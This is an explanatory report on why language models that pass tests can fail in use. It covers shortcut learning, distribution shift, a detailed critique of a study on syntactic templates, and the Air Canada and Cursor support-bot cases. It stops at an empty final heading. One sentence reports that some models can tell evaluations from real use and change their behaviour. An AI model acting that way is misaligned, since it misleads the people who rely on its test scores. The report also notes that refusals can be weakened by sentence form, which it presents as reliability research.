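# Reliability risks of language models in customer service, scientific summaries and financial reporting

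## How a model can pass its tests and fail in use

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use language models to answer customers and help prepare accounts, and researchers and doctors use them to summarise papers and patients' records. A reliable model gives a correct output every time the task comes up, and a good score on one test can't establish that. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeat, the same five averaged 85.8%. That drop of more than ten points is large for easy questions, although everyday office work is probably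 easier for models than this test, because the team built the groups from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images.

### Training, and what a test can miss

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses with sample conversations and scores for good and bad answers. Recent improvements come increasingly from this second stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In both stages, the adjustments depend mostly on the model's output rather than on how the model produced it.

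Developers then test the model, often on examples held back from the same collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment that shows what such a test can miss. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-back pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. A network that classified the pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, would have scored just as well on the first test.

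Position is a shortcut in this example, meaning a feature that a model relies on because it predicted the right answer in training, even though it doesn't determine the right answer. The link between position and shape is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but can fail outside it. A data set can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses as shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays well at the hospitals whose scans it had trained on, but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

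### Word overlap: an early case in language

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports a shortcut of this kind in models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both contain all of its words. A model that only checks for shared words will accept both inferences.

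Models could learn to rely on shared words because these usually pointed to the right answer in the training data. In a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which word overlap pointed to the right answer and 261 in which it pointed to the wrong one. About half of those 261 contained a negation, which a model could use as another easy cue. The researchers then generated 30,000 new pairs from templates. Half of these would mislead a model that relied on word overlap or on one of two narrower rules: accepting any unbroken stretch of the original sentence as true, or accepting any complete phrase or clause within it.

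BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, it scored at least 95% where a rule gave the right answer. Where the rule gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for complete clauses, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To check whether the new sentences were simply hard, the team gave a sample of them to 95 people recruited online. They averaged 76% but did about equally well on both halves, so the rules do not seem to have caused their mistakes. A more telling check was to retrain BERT with 30,000 extra pairs of the same types, after which it made almost no errors on the new test. Since only the training data had changed, this is strong evidence that BERT had learned the shortcut from its original training data. However, when the team left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT sometimes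 failed on those types. It rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, probably because the passives in its extra training were all invalid ones.

Later models mostly stopped making this particular mistake but still made some related ones. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found that GPT-4 scored 100% on the misleading word-overlap pairs but 73.5% on the misleading unbroken stretches. Adding an irrelevant truism with a negation in it, such as "and green is not red", cut its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 85.6% to 54.3%. Results also depend on the prompt. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested models without post-training and saw poor results on McCoy's pairs until the prompt included a few worked examples. Yuan and colleagues, who mostly tested chat models, found that worked examples hurt performance more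 often than they helped. None of these models is current, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems a company would buy in late 2026.

Language models can still learn to rely on meaningless cues in their training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. It could search the web or run computer code. In one version, the researchers put a meaningless tag, worded like the label of a web index, on every factual question. They later added the tag to school mathematics problems, where a web search is no help. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. Its answers were almost as accurate with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so marking only the final answers would have missed the habit.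 Because the researchers planted the tag on purpose, the 40.1% figure is not an estimate of how often commercial agents make this mistake. Tags that hinted at computer code had little effect, apparently because the agent never got much better at the mathematics problems that carried them in training. If that explanation is right, learning a task well can make a shortcut more likely. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut based on ordinary sentence patterns in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, which the next section discusses.

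### When the cases change

A shortcut does little visible damage while the cases in use resemble the cases in training. Statisticians have an exact way to state how the two differ. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in the data that developers trained or tested the model on. The joint distribution is a product of two parts:

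P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first part, P(x), is how often each input turns up. The second, P(y | x), is how likely each answer is to be the right one for a given input. Either can change while the other stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the usual name, covariate shift, for a change in P(x) alone, and give the example of a vision system that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night. A change in P(y | x) goes by the name of concept shift or concept drift. (Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) add label shift, a change in how common each answer is, which comes from splitting the same product the other way round.)

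Suppose an airline tests its chatbot on last year's customer emails, which were mostly in full sentences. It then opens a messaging service, where a customer asks for a refund by writing "cancelled tues flight, money back??". The wording is new but the right answer is the same, so this is a change in P(x). If the airline instead shortens its refund period, a message worded exactly as before now has a different right answer, which is a change in P(y | x).

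A change in customers' wording and a change in company policy call for different checks. Suppose the chatbot answers 98% of enquiries correctly in familiar wording and 70% in new wording. If a tenth of customers use the new wording, overall accuracy is 95.2%; if half do, it falls to 84%, although the chatbot itself hasn't changed. Testing it on a fresh sample of messages would reveal the drop. After a policy change, staff must also correct the answer key before marking the replies. If they use last month's key, they will keep recording the old score while customers get the wrong refund period. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y | x), which is what such a model is trained to learn.

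A company can reduce the problem by giving the model the current policy along with each customer's message. The policy is then part of the input x, so an overnight change in policy becomes a change in the input. This works only if someone has replaced the old policy document and the model follows the new one over what it learned in training.

An error that appears after a shift is not enough to prove that the model used a shortcut. A chatbot that had learned a refund rule without any shortcut would still give wrong answers after the rule changed. To show a shortcut, an investigator has to vary the suspected feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes with it. Customer complaints and newspaper reports seldom include such an experiment, so the cause of the error usually remains unknown.

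### Where the work departs from the training text

Hodge and colleagues, who write mainly about vehicles and robots, distinguish inputs outside the range a system was designed for from inputs within that range that its training data barely covered. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the range, while a rare European sign is within it but may appear in too few training pictures for the car's software to learn it. Much of the work that companies give language models resembles the rare European sign, because they bought the system to do that work but the training text contains little or none of it.

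In customer service, scientific summaries and financial reporting, a model has to take its answers from the documents it is given. An airline's internal refund rules are private and change over time, while the internet has many refund rules from other airlines and other years, so a model can easily produce a plausible wrong answer. A research summary often covers a finding newer than the model's training data, and the familiar conclusions of older papers can distort the summary. In accounting, the relevant figure is specific to one company and one period, so a model can't get last quarter's travel costs from general knowledge.

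A hallucination is content that is false or has no basis in the model's sources, whatever its cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a trial in which three popular models were asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation. None got the title or the year right. The paper also argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce some errors even if its training text contained none. A hallucination therefore need not come from a bad source or a shortcut.

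According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review, hallucinations have become less common, but some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Test scores from such models may not reflect how they behave outside tests.

### How much an error matters

Engineers traditionally call a system "safety-critical" only if its failure can kill or injure people, as with an aircraft's autopilot. Hodge and colleagues use a wider definition that includes environmental harm and substantial economic loss, though the systems they study are physical. Writers on language models have stretched the term further. In the university news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe lists customer enquiries, clinical notes and financial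 reports as work the problem could affect, and quotes a researcher who warns that models now operate in "safety-critical domains". Clinical notes fit the traditional meaning. A large error in published accounts might qualify under the wider definition, but a wrong answer about a refund hardly does, and calling it safety-critical blurs a distinction that matters when a company decides how much checking to pay for.

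Ranking errors by how severe the harm is, how often they occur and how likely somebody is to notice them in time works better than ranking them by the label. Manufacturers have long assessed machine parts in much the same way, using a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis.

A wrong refund answer may cost one customer a few hundred dollars, but a chatbot can repeat it in thousands of conversations. Customers are unlikely to notice the error, since they asked because they didn't know the answer. A summary of a patient's record that leaves out a drug allergy could kill the patient, so even a very low rate of such omissions is serious. A doctor who reads only the summary will have no sign that anything is missing. A wrong total in draft accounts could mislead investors, but accountants routinely compare totals with the ledger and have a fair chance of catching it. They are less likely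 to catch an expense in the wrong category, because the totals still agree.

The chance of noticing an error also depends on who checks, and when. System release is the decision to put a system into use. Output release is the decision to send out one answer or document that it produced. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar division for autonomous machines, where independent testers examine a model before deployment and monitoring continues while the machine runs. An airline makes a system release decision when it launches a chatbot and again at each update. After that, customers usually get the chatbot's answers without an employee reading them first, so nearly all the protection has to come from the tests before launch and any automatic checks on each answer. An accounting firm can accept a weaker system if a qualified person compares every draft with the records before it leaves the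 office. If that person only skims the drafts, the firm relies on tests and automatic checks almost as much as the airline does.

Test scores are mainly useful for deciding whether to release a system. With an accuracy of 95%, a manager can expect about fifty wrong answers in a thousand, but can't tell from the score which answers are wrong. Someone has to compare each answer with its source to find them. The section on testing a system and checking its output describes the methods for this separate task.

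## An experiment on sentence patterns mistaken for subject matter

*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, which Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, describes a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The two questions have the same sequence of parts of speech (adverb, verb, proper noun, verb). The researchers call such a sequence a syntactic template if it recurs often in a body of text. They suspected that models learn to link particular templates with particular subjects, and then rely on the template instead of the question's meaning. Such a model might answer "France" to a question about the food in Paris if the question were worded like one about geography.

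One odd answer proves little, because the word "Paris" might be enough to bring up "France" whatever surrounds it. The researchers therefore had to vary the template, the words and the meaning separately. They describe each example by its domain d (the subject area), its template t and the things it names, such as Paris and France. A template can serve as a cue to a domain when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

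P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

If 40% of geography questions followed one template, compared with 2% of all questions, a model could treat that template as a sign of geography. The researchers call such a link spurious, but comparing the two percentages only measures its strength. Questions that begin with "where" do tend to be about places, so a model that learns this link has learned something true. The link causes errors when a familiar template appears with a different subject, so the experiments focus on that case.

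### Five wordings of one prompt

The researchers used five kinds of wording. The table shows each one for a template about countries, where the model has to supply the missing last word, "France".

| Setting | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing; this is the wording from training | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | The words, but not the meaning or the template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
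| Antonym | The meaning, but not the template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Random words replace the original ones in the same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

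A model that has only memorised a string of words will do well on the exact wording and badly on synonyms. Antonyms show whether a model reacts to a change of meaning, and disfluent prompts show whether the template alone is enough when no meaning is left. Paraphrases keep the meaning but drop the template, so a model that depends on the template should do badly on them.

The antonym version is a weaker test than it looks because it reverses both "have" and "association", and the two reversals partly cancel. If Paris lacks a detachment from France, it is presumably attached to France, so a model that took full account of the meaning could still reasonably finish the sentence with "France".

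The paper also combines the settings into one number for each domain. Let M(e | p) be the probability that the model gives the right answer e to prompt p. Then

R(d) = E[M(e | p⁻)] + E[M(e | p⁺)]

where E stands for an average, p⁻ is an antonym or disfluent prompt, and p⁺ is an exact or synonym prompt. The researchers infer a template shortcut if the model does well on the prompts that keep their meaning and if R is much higher with a domain's own templates than with those of another domain. The second condition matters more, because a model that had simply learned the task would meet the first. The published results are accuracies for each setting rather than values of R.

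### Teaching a model one template for each kind of fact

For the main experiment, the team further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects, built from a collection of facts in Wikipedia. The facts were of 17 kinds, such as the country a place is in or a person's occupation. Each kind had a single template, so P(t | d) in the notation above was 1. If no two kinds shared a template, the average template made up about 6% of the set.

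The researchers then tested each fact with its own template (in-domain) and with a template from another kind of fact (cross-domain). For example, a cross-domain prompt might ask about Paris in the sentence pattern the model had learned for the genres of creative works. The table gives the in-domain score first and the cross-domain score second for the post-trained versions of OLMo-2. A score of 1.00 means every answer was right.

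| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another kind of fact. The team ran the same test on versions without post-training, and the average drop over all six models was 51 points. Neither size nor post-training eliminated the problem. When the template came from the same kind of fact, antonyms barely lowered scores, and the largest model scored 0.93 with both antonyms and synonyms.

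On disfluent prompts, which were made of random words, the models in the table were right only 13% to 24% of the time in-domain, and the largest model did worst. Zewe writes in the university's article about the study that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. The antonym scores come close to supporting that claim, but the disfluent scores do not, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical example. The sequence of parts of speech was seldom enough to produce the answer unless the words also made some sense.

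Paraphrases lowered the smallest model's in-domain score from 0.93 to 0.53, while the largest model's fell only to 0.84. Larger models had apparently learned the facts in a way that depended less on exact wording. The researchers also suggest that the 13B model relied more on syntax when the meaning was unclear, because its score fell 37 points on antonyms and 51 on synonyms when the template changed. The opposite reading seems more natural, since a model that relied more on the template in the antonym prompts should have lost more points there.

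The researchers chose which template went with which kind of fact, so this experiment is good evidence that a model can learn such a link. How serious the link is depends on what other clues the sentences contained. The researchers wrote every template as a vague statement that one thing is associated with another, and avoided phrases such as "is located in", so that the wording would not reveal the kind of fact. A model could not tell from a sentence's meaning whether to finish it with a country, a continent or a genre. The training set had about two examples per subject, so the template may often have been the model's only clue to which fact was wanted.

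Some of the answers marked wrong therefore look reasonable. In one example, Catalonia was put into the template used to identify what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", as it had been trained to do with that template, but the answer key had "Spain". The experiment doesn't show that a template would override an explicit question such as "Where is Paris located?"

### Testing a model that is already trained

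*Learning the Wrong Lessons* proposes a three-step procedure for companies that buy a model and so cannot control the sentences in its training data. First, testers collect templates from data that the model probably trained on. The researchers used FlanV2, which pairs each task with a fixed set of question wordings, but a program can also extract common templates from ordinary text. Second, testers combine every test item with every template to make the exact prompts, then write synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrased versions of each. With 200 items and 10 templates, these four versions add 8,000 prompts.

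In the third step, testers run the exact prompts and sort them by the model's answers. If the model gets an item right with a certain template, that combination counts as in-domain. If it gets the item wrong, the combination counts as cross-domain. Testers discard any item that the model gets right with every template, since it has no cross-domain counterpart. They then score the other four settings separately for the two groups and compare the results with a set of profiles:

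| Profile | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| Memorised answers | High in every setting | The same |
| Memorised prompts | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Word-based shortcut | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low in every setting |
| Syntax-based shortcut | High on antonym and disfluent too | Low |

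One of the tests used Sentiment140, a set of short social media posts that the model has to label as positive, negative or neutral. The next table gives the in-domain and cross-domain scores. The paper doesn't state how many prompts each score is based on, so the last column, added for this report, shows the smallest in-domain and cross-domain groups that could produce the published decimals.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase | Smallest groups that fit |
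|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 | 39 and 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 6 and 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 | 8 and 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 | 16 and 14 |

The researchers conclude that even large commercial models rely on a link between syntax and domain, because scores on synonyms fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. But the other results fit that conclusion poorly. A syntax-based shortcut should produce high in-domain scores on antonyms and random words. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and 0.25 on these, and guessing among three labels would give about 0.33. OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have trained on this data, scored 0.46 and 0.15. By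 the paper's own profiles, both look more like models with a word-based shortcut.

The antonym scores are hard to interpret because these prompts asked which attitude a post did *not* have, but the answer key kept the original label. When GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral" about a post labeled "positive", it gave a sensible answer but got no credit. A low antonym score may therefore mean that the model followed the prompt's meaning.

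The researchers read Llama-4-Maverick's results as a sign of memorisation because its scores hardly changed between the two groups. They based this on another task, E-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its E-SNLI score went from 0.84 to 0.81 on synonyms and from 0.60 to 0.56 on random words. On the sentiment posts, its synonym score was also steady, but at 0.33, which is no better than guessing. A model that had memorised the E-SNLI answers should score high everywhere, but Llama did clearly better on synonyms and paraphrases than on antonyms and random words. Its E-SNLI results therefore fit a model that had learned the task correctly at least as well as one that had memorised the answers.

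Small groups add to the doubt. All four of GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores are whole eighths (8/8, 4/8, 2/8 and 7/8), and all four of its cross-domain scores are whole ninths. Larger groups could give the same decimals, but it would be quite a coincidence if every score landed on such simple fractions. In groups of eight and nine, one answer moves the score by more than ten points. If GPT-4o's groups had 16 and 14 independent prompts and did not really differ, a gap on synonyms as large as the published one would arise about 14% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, with eight and nine, the figure is about 3%.

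Results on two other tasks mostly point in the same direction. When the models summarised news articles, GPT-4o's synonym score fell from 0.81 to 0.38, although the cross-domain scores fit a group of only eight. A summary counted as correct if it shared enough two-word sequences with a reference summary, which is a rough measure of accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the fall was smaller, from 0.80 to 0.64.

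### What the sorting does to the scores

How the third step forms its groups is a bigger problem than their size. It puts a prompt in the in-domain group if the model answered it correctly, then tests the model on a close variant of that prompt. Prompts vary in difficulty because some posts are more ambiguous than others and some templates are clumsier. The prompts a model gets right will be easier on average, and so will their synonym versions. The in-domain score would therefore be higher even if the model had no shortcut.

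The paper doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but a made-up example can illustrate it. Suppose a model with no template shortcut answers 100 prompts. It has a 90% chance of getting each of the 50 easy ones right and a 30% chance for each of the 50 hard ones. On the exact wording, it gets 60 right (45 easy and 15 hard), and these become the in-domain group. The 40 it gets wrong (5 easy and 35 hard) become the cross-domain group. If the words are then replaced with synonyms that don't change how hard each prompt is, the model on average gets 45 of the 60 in-domain prompts right (75%) and 15 of the 40 cross-domain prompts right (37.5%).

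That gap is slightly larger than GPT-4o's, and sorting alone produced it. The numbers in the example are invented, so it shows only that GPT-4o's synonym scores can't establish whether the model has the shortcut. The example also leaves out the rule that discards items a model got right with every template. Applying that rule would probably narrow the gap. But the paper mentions no matching rule for items that a model got wrong with every template, and those would widen the gap if they stayed in the cross-domain group.

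The sorting also means that a "cross-domain" template doesn't always come from a different subject. A template written for sentiment questions counts as cross-domain for any post that the model mislabelled with it, even though the subject is the same. The OLMo-2 results don't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned the templates to subjects before they tested the models.

Testers could run the procedure with newly written templates that are absent from the model's training data. If the gap stayed the same, a learned link to those templates could not be the cause. For OLMo-2, whose training data is public, testers could also group the templates by their source data set, without using the model's earlier answers.

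The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They also did not test the tasks that Zewe lists as at risk, so the study has no error rates for customer enquiries, clinical notes or financial reports.

### Later work on wording

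Later studies confirm that wording affects answers but disagree about which features of the wording matter. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) reworded mathematics questions that models had answered wrongly, using templates from questions the models had answered correctly. The models often answered the reworded questions correctly. The authors conclude that many of the original errors came from unfamiliar phrasing rather than a lack of mathematical ability. However, the new sentences were also simpler, which could help even a model that did not rely on familiar templates. And because the test included only questions that the models had first answered wrongly, they would have answered some correctly after any rewording, as happened with 15 of the 40 failed prompts in the made-up example.

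*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on paraphrases of simple factual questions. The paraphrases that made the model's answer wrong overlapped heavily with those that didn't, in both length and depth of grammatical structure. This counts against complexity as a general explanation for the errors, at least for short questions, because the paraphrases that caused errors should then have been longer or more complex. Particular templates may still cause errors, since two sentences can be equally long and complex but follow different patterns.

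There is some evidence on reasoning models too. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) propose a useful standard in *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, which is that a model that really reasons about a logic problem should stay as accurate when the problem is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. The models in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) fall somewhat short of a similar standard. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen-3 32B scored 81.8% on the original questions and an average of 80.3% on paraphrases, but it answered every paraphrase correctly for only 69.8% of the questions. The 4B version dropped further, from 67.5% to 48.3%.

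The 32B model's average barely moved, so the paraphrases were hardly more difficult overall, and the errors must have fallen on different wordings for different questions. Occasional random errors would also produce part of the 12-point gap, because one wrong answer among several paraphrases is enough to fail a question. These results therefore show that reasoning doesn't make a model's answers fully consistent, but they don't tie the errors to a learned template. None of this later work repeats the experiment with one template for each kind of fact, so it is unclear how strongly the models on sale in late 2026 would show the effect.

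Errors from a learned shortcut may also be unusually hard to catch. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented profiles of 20,000 people and linked surnames to facts such as the city of birth. They controlled the strength of the link with a number, ρ, where 0 means the surname is unrelated to the fact and 1 means it determines the fact. They trained small models on some of the profiles and tested several standard methods for detecting hallucinations, including measures of how uncertain a model is about its next word. These methods worked worse as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. A model that has learned to connect a surname with a city will name that city with confidence, even for a person who wasn't in its training data.

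The same team also tested commercial and open models, including GPT-5. The models were more confident, even in wrong answers, when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Shared articles are only a rough proxy for a shortcut, so this evidence is weaker than the surname experiment. Still, an airline that sends a chatbot's answer to a human only when the model seems unsure should not expect to catch these errors.

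Shaib and colleagues tested no remedy, but they recommend training data with more varied sentence patterns within each domain. The best support for this comes from research on refusals of harmful requests, which Shaib and colleagues found could be weakened by learned sentence patterns. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that refusals in 16 open models depended partly on sentence form. In a small trial, more varied training data largely reduced the problem. These results do not show whether the same remedy would improve factual answers.

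Variety only helps against patterns that developers think to vary. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for shortcuts that nobody planted in classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. A language model reads samples of the training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns, including sentence structures, that shouldn't matter. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Another model then edits texts to change the pattern, and the researchers check whether the classifier's answer changes. A company could apply this method to a program that routes customers' emails to departments. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that writes its own replies, because two differently worded replies can both be correct.

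## An airline chatbot that misstated the refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares and kept a screenshot of the answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes part of it. According to the chatbot, customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

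The chatbot's answer was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in it linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests for these fares once travel was complete. Moffatt paid the full fare of C$794.98 for the flight out on 12 November and C$845.38 for the flight back on 18 November. Moffatt first applied for a refund on 17 November, the day before the return flight, so the linked page arguably allowed part of the claim, but the decision doesn't discuss this. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent in the screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

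### Why the airline had to pay

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to show that five things are more likely than not to be true.

| What the customer must show | How it applied to Moffatt |
|---|---|
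| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| It made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong |
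| The customer lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Taken literally, this would also have excused it from liability for anything its telephone staff told a customer. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and summaries of the case often present his description as Air Canada's own argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website, where the airline was responsible for all information, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

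Air Canada's argument about the link was more reasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline would have had a better case if the chatbot had told customers to confirm the rule before booking, but the part of the answer quoted in the decision contains no such warning.

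The decision leaves two questions open. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it. And he did not say how much care would have been enough. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, for example with the repeated trials described in the next section, might escape liability for a rare error.

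The Civil Resolution Tribunal needed the price of a bereavement fare to calculate Moffatt's loss. Moffatt recalled a figure of about C$380 each way from a phone call with an Air Canada employee. The airline was best placed to correct this but offered no evidence, so Rivers accepted it. With taxes and charges added, the reduced price of both flights came to C$979.48. Rivers subtracted this from the C$1,630.36 he thought Moffatt had paid and awarded damages of C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The published figures contain two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, and the reduced price of the outward flight should be C$464.23 instead of C$474.23. Correcting both errors gives damages of C$670.88.

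### What kind of chatbot it was

The decision does not establish that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have matched keywords in the question to answers written in advance, in which case the script was wrong or out of date. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The built-in link and the employee's remark about updating the chatbot are consistent with a script but don't rule out a language model.

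Later accounts tend to omit this uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, covers the case under a heading about AI hallucinations. The case settled who paid for a wrong answer, but it isn't evidence about learned shortcuts, or even about language models. If the chatbot was using a script left over from a more generous policy, the fault would be the kind of change in P(y | x) described in the first section, and an employee could have fixed it by editing a sentence. The decision doesn't record whether the policy had ever been different.

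### A policy that an AI system did invent

An incident at Anysphere, the company that makes the coding assistant Cursor, provides better evidence about the technology. In April 2025, users found that logging in on one computer ended their session on another. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply signed "Sam". *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) quotes the reply, which described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI and posted the news on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation of a policy change.

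Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell then answered on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company had recently changed how it secured sessions and was investigating whether that had caused the logouts. They apparently came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault occurred on slow connections.

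Truell didn't name the model, but a script is unlikely to give a specific explanation based on a rule the company never had, so the bot was almost certainly a language model that hallucinated the rule. One-device limits are common in software licences, and the model may have fallen back on that familiar pattern. The cause remains unknown because Anysphere published neither the bot's instructions nor a controlled experiment that could show whether it did.

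The damage is also hard to measure. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number, and eWeek mentions only threats to cancel.

### Why customers could not tell

Customers can check most facts against an independent source, but they usually can't do this with a company's policy, because the company makes the rule and its own support desk is normally the best authority on it. They can't rely on common sense either, since real policies are often arbitrary. Air Canada required grieving customers to apply before the end of the trip, which is no more natural than the rule its chatbot gave.

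The invented Cursor policy was especially convincing because it explained something users had already seen. A one-device rule would log people out when they switched computers, and so did the fault, so users couldn't tell from the logouts which explanation was right. Searching the company's website would not have settled the matter, because a rule missing from the site might be too new to have a page. Moffatt could at least have found a page on the airline's website that contradicted the chatbot.

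Both errors came to light because customers had a reason to object. Air Canada refused to pay the refund its chatbot had promised, and Cursor's users were annoyed enough to complain in public. If Air Canada's chatbot had instead told grieving customers that no discount existed, most would have paid the full fare and never learned of the error. Complaints and court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots wrongly deny customers something.

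### A German ruling and a Californian law

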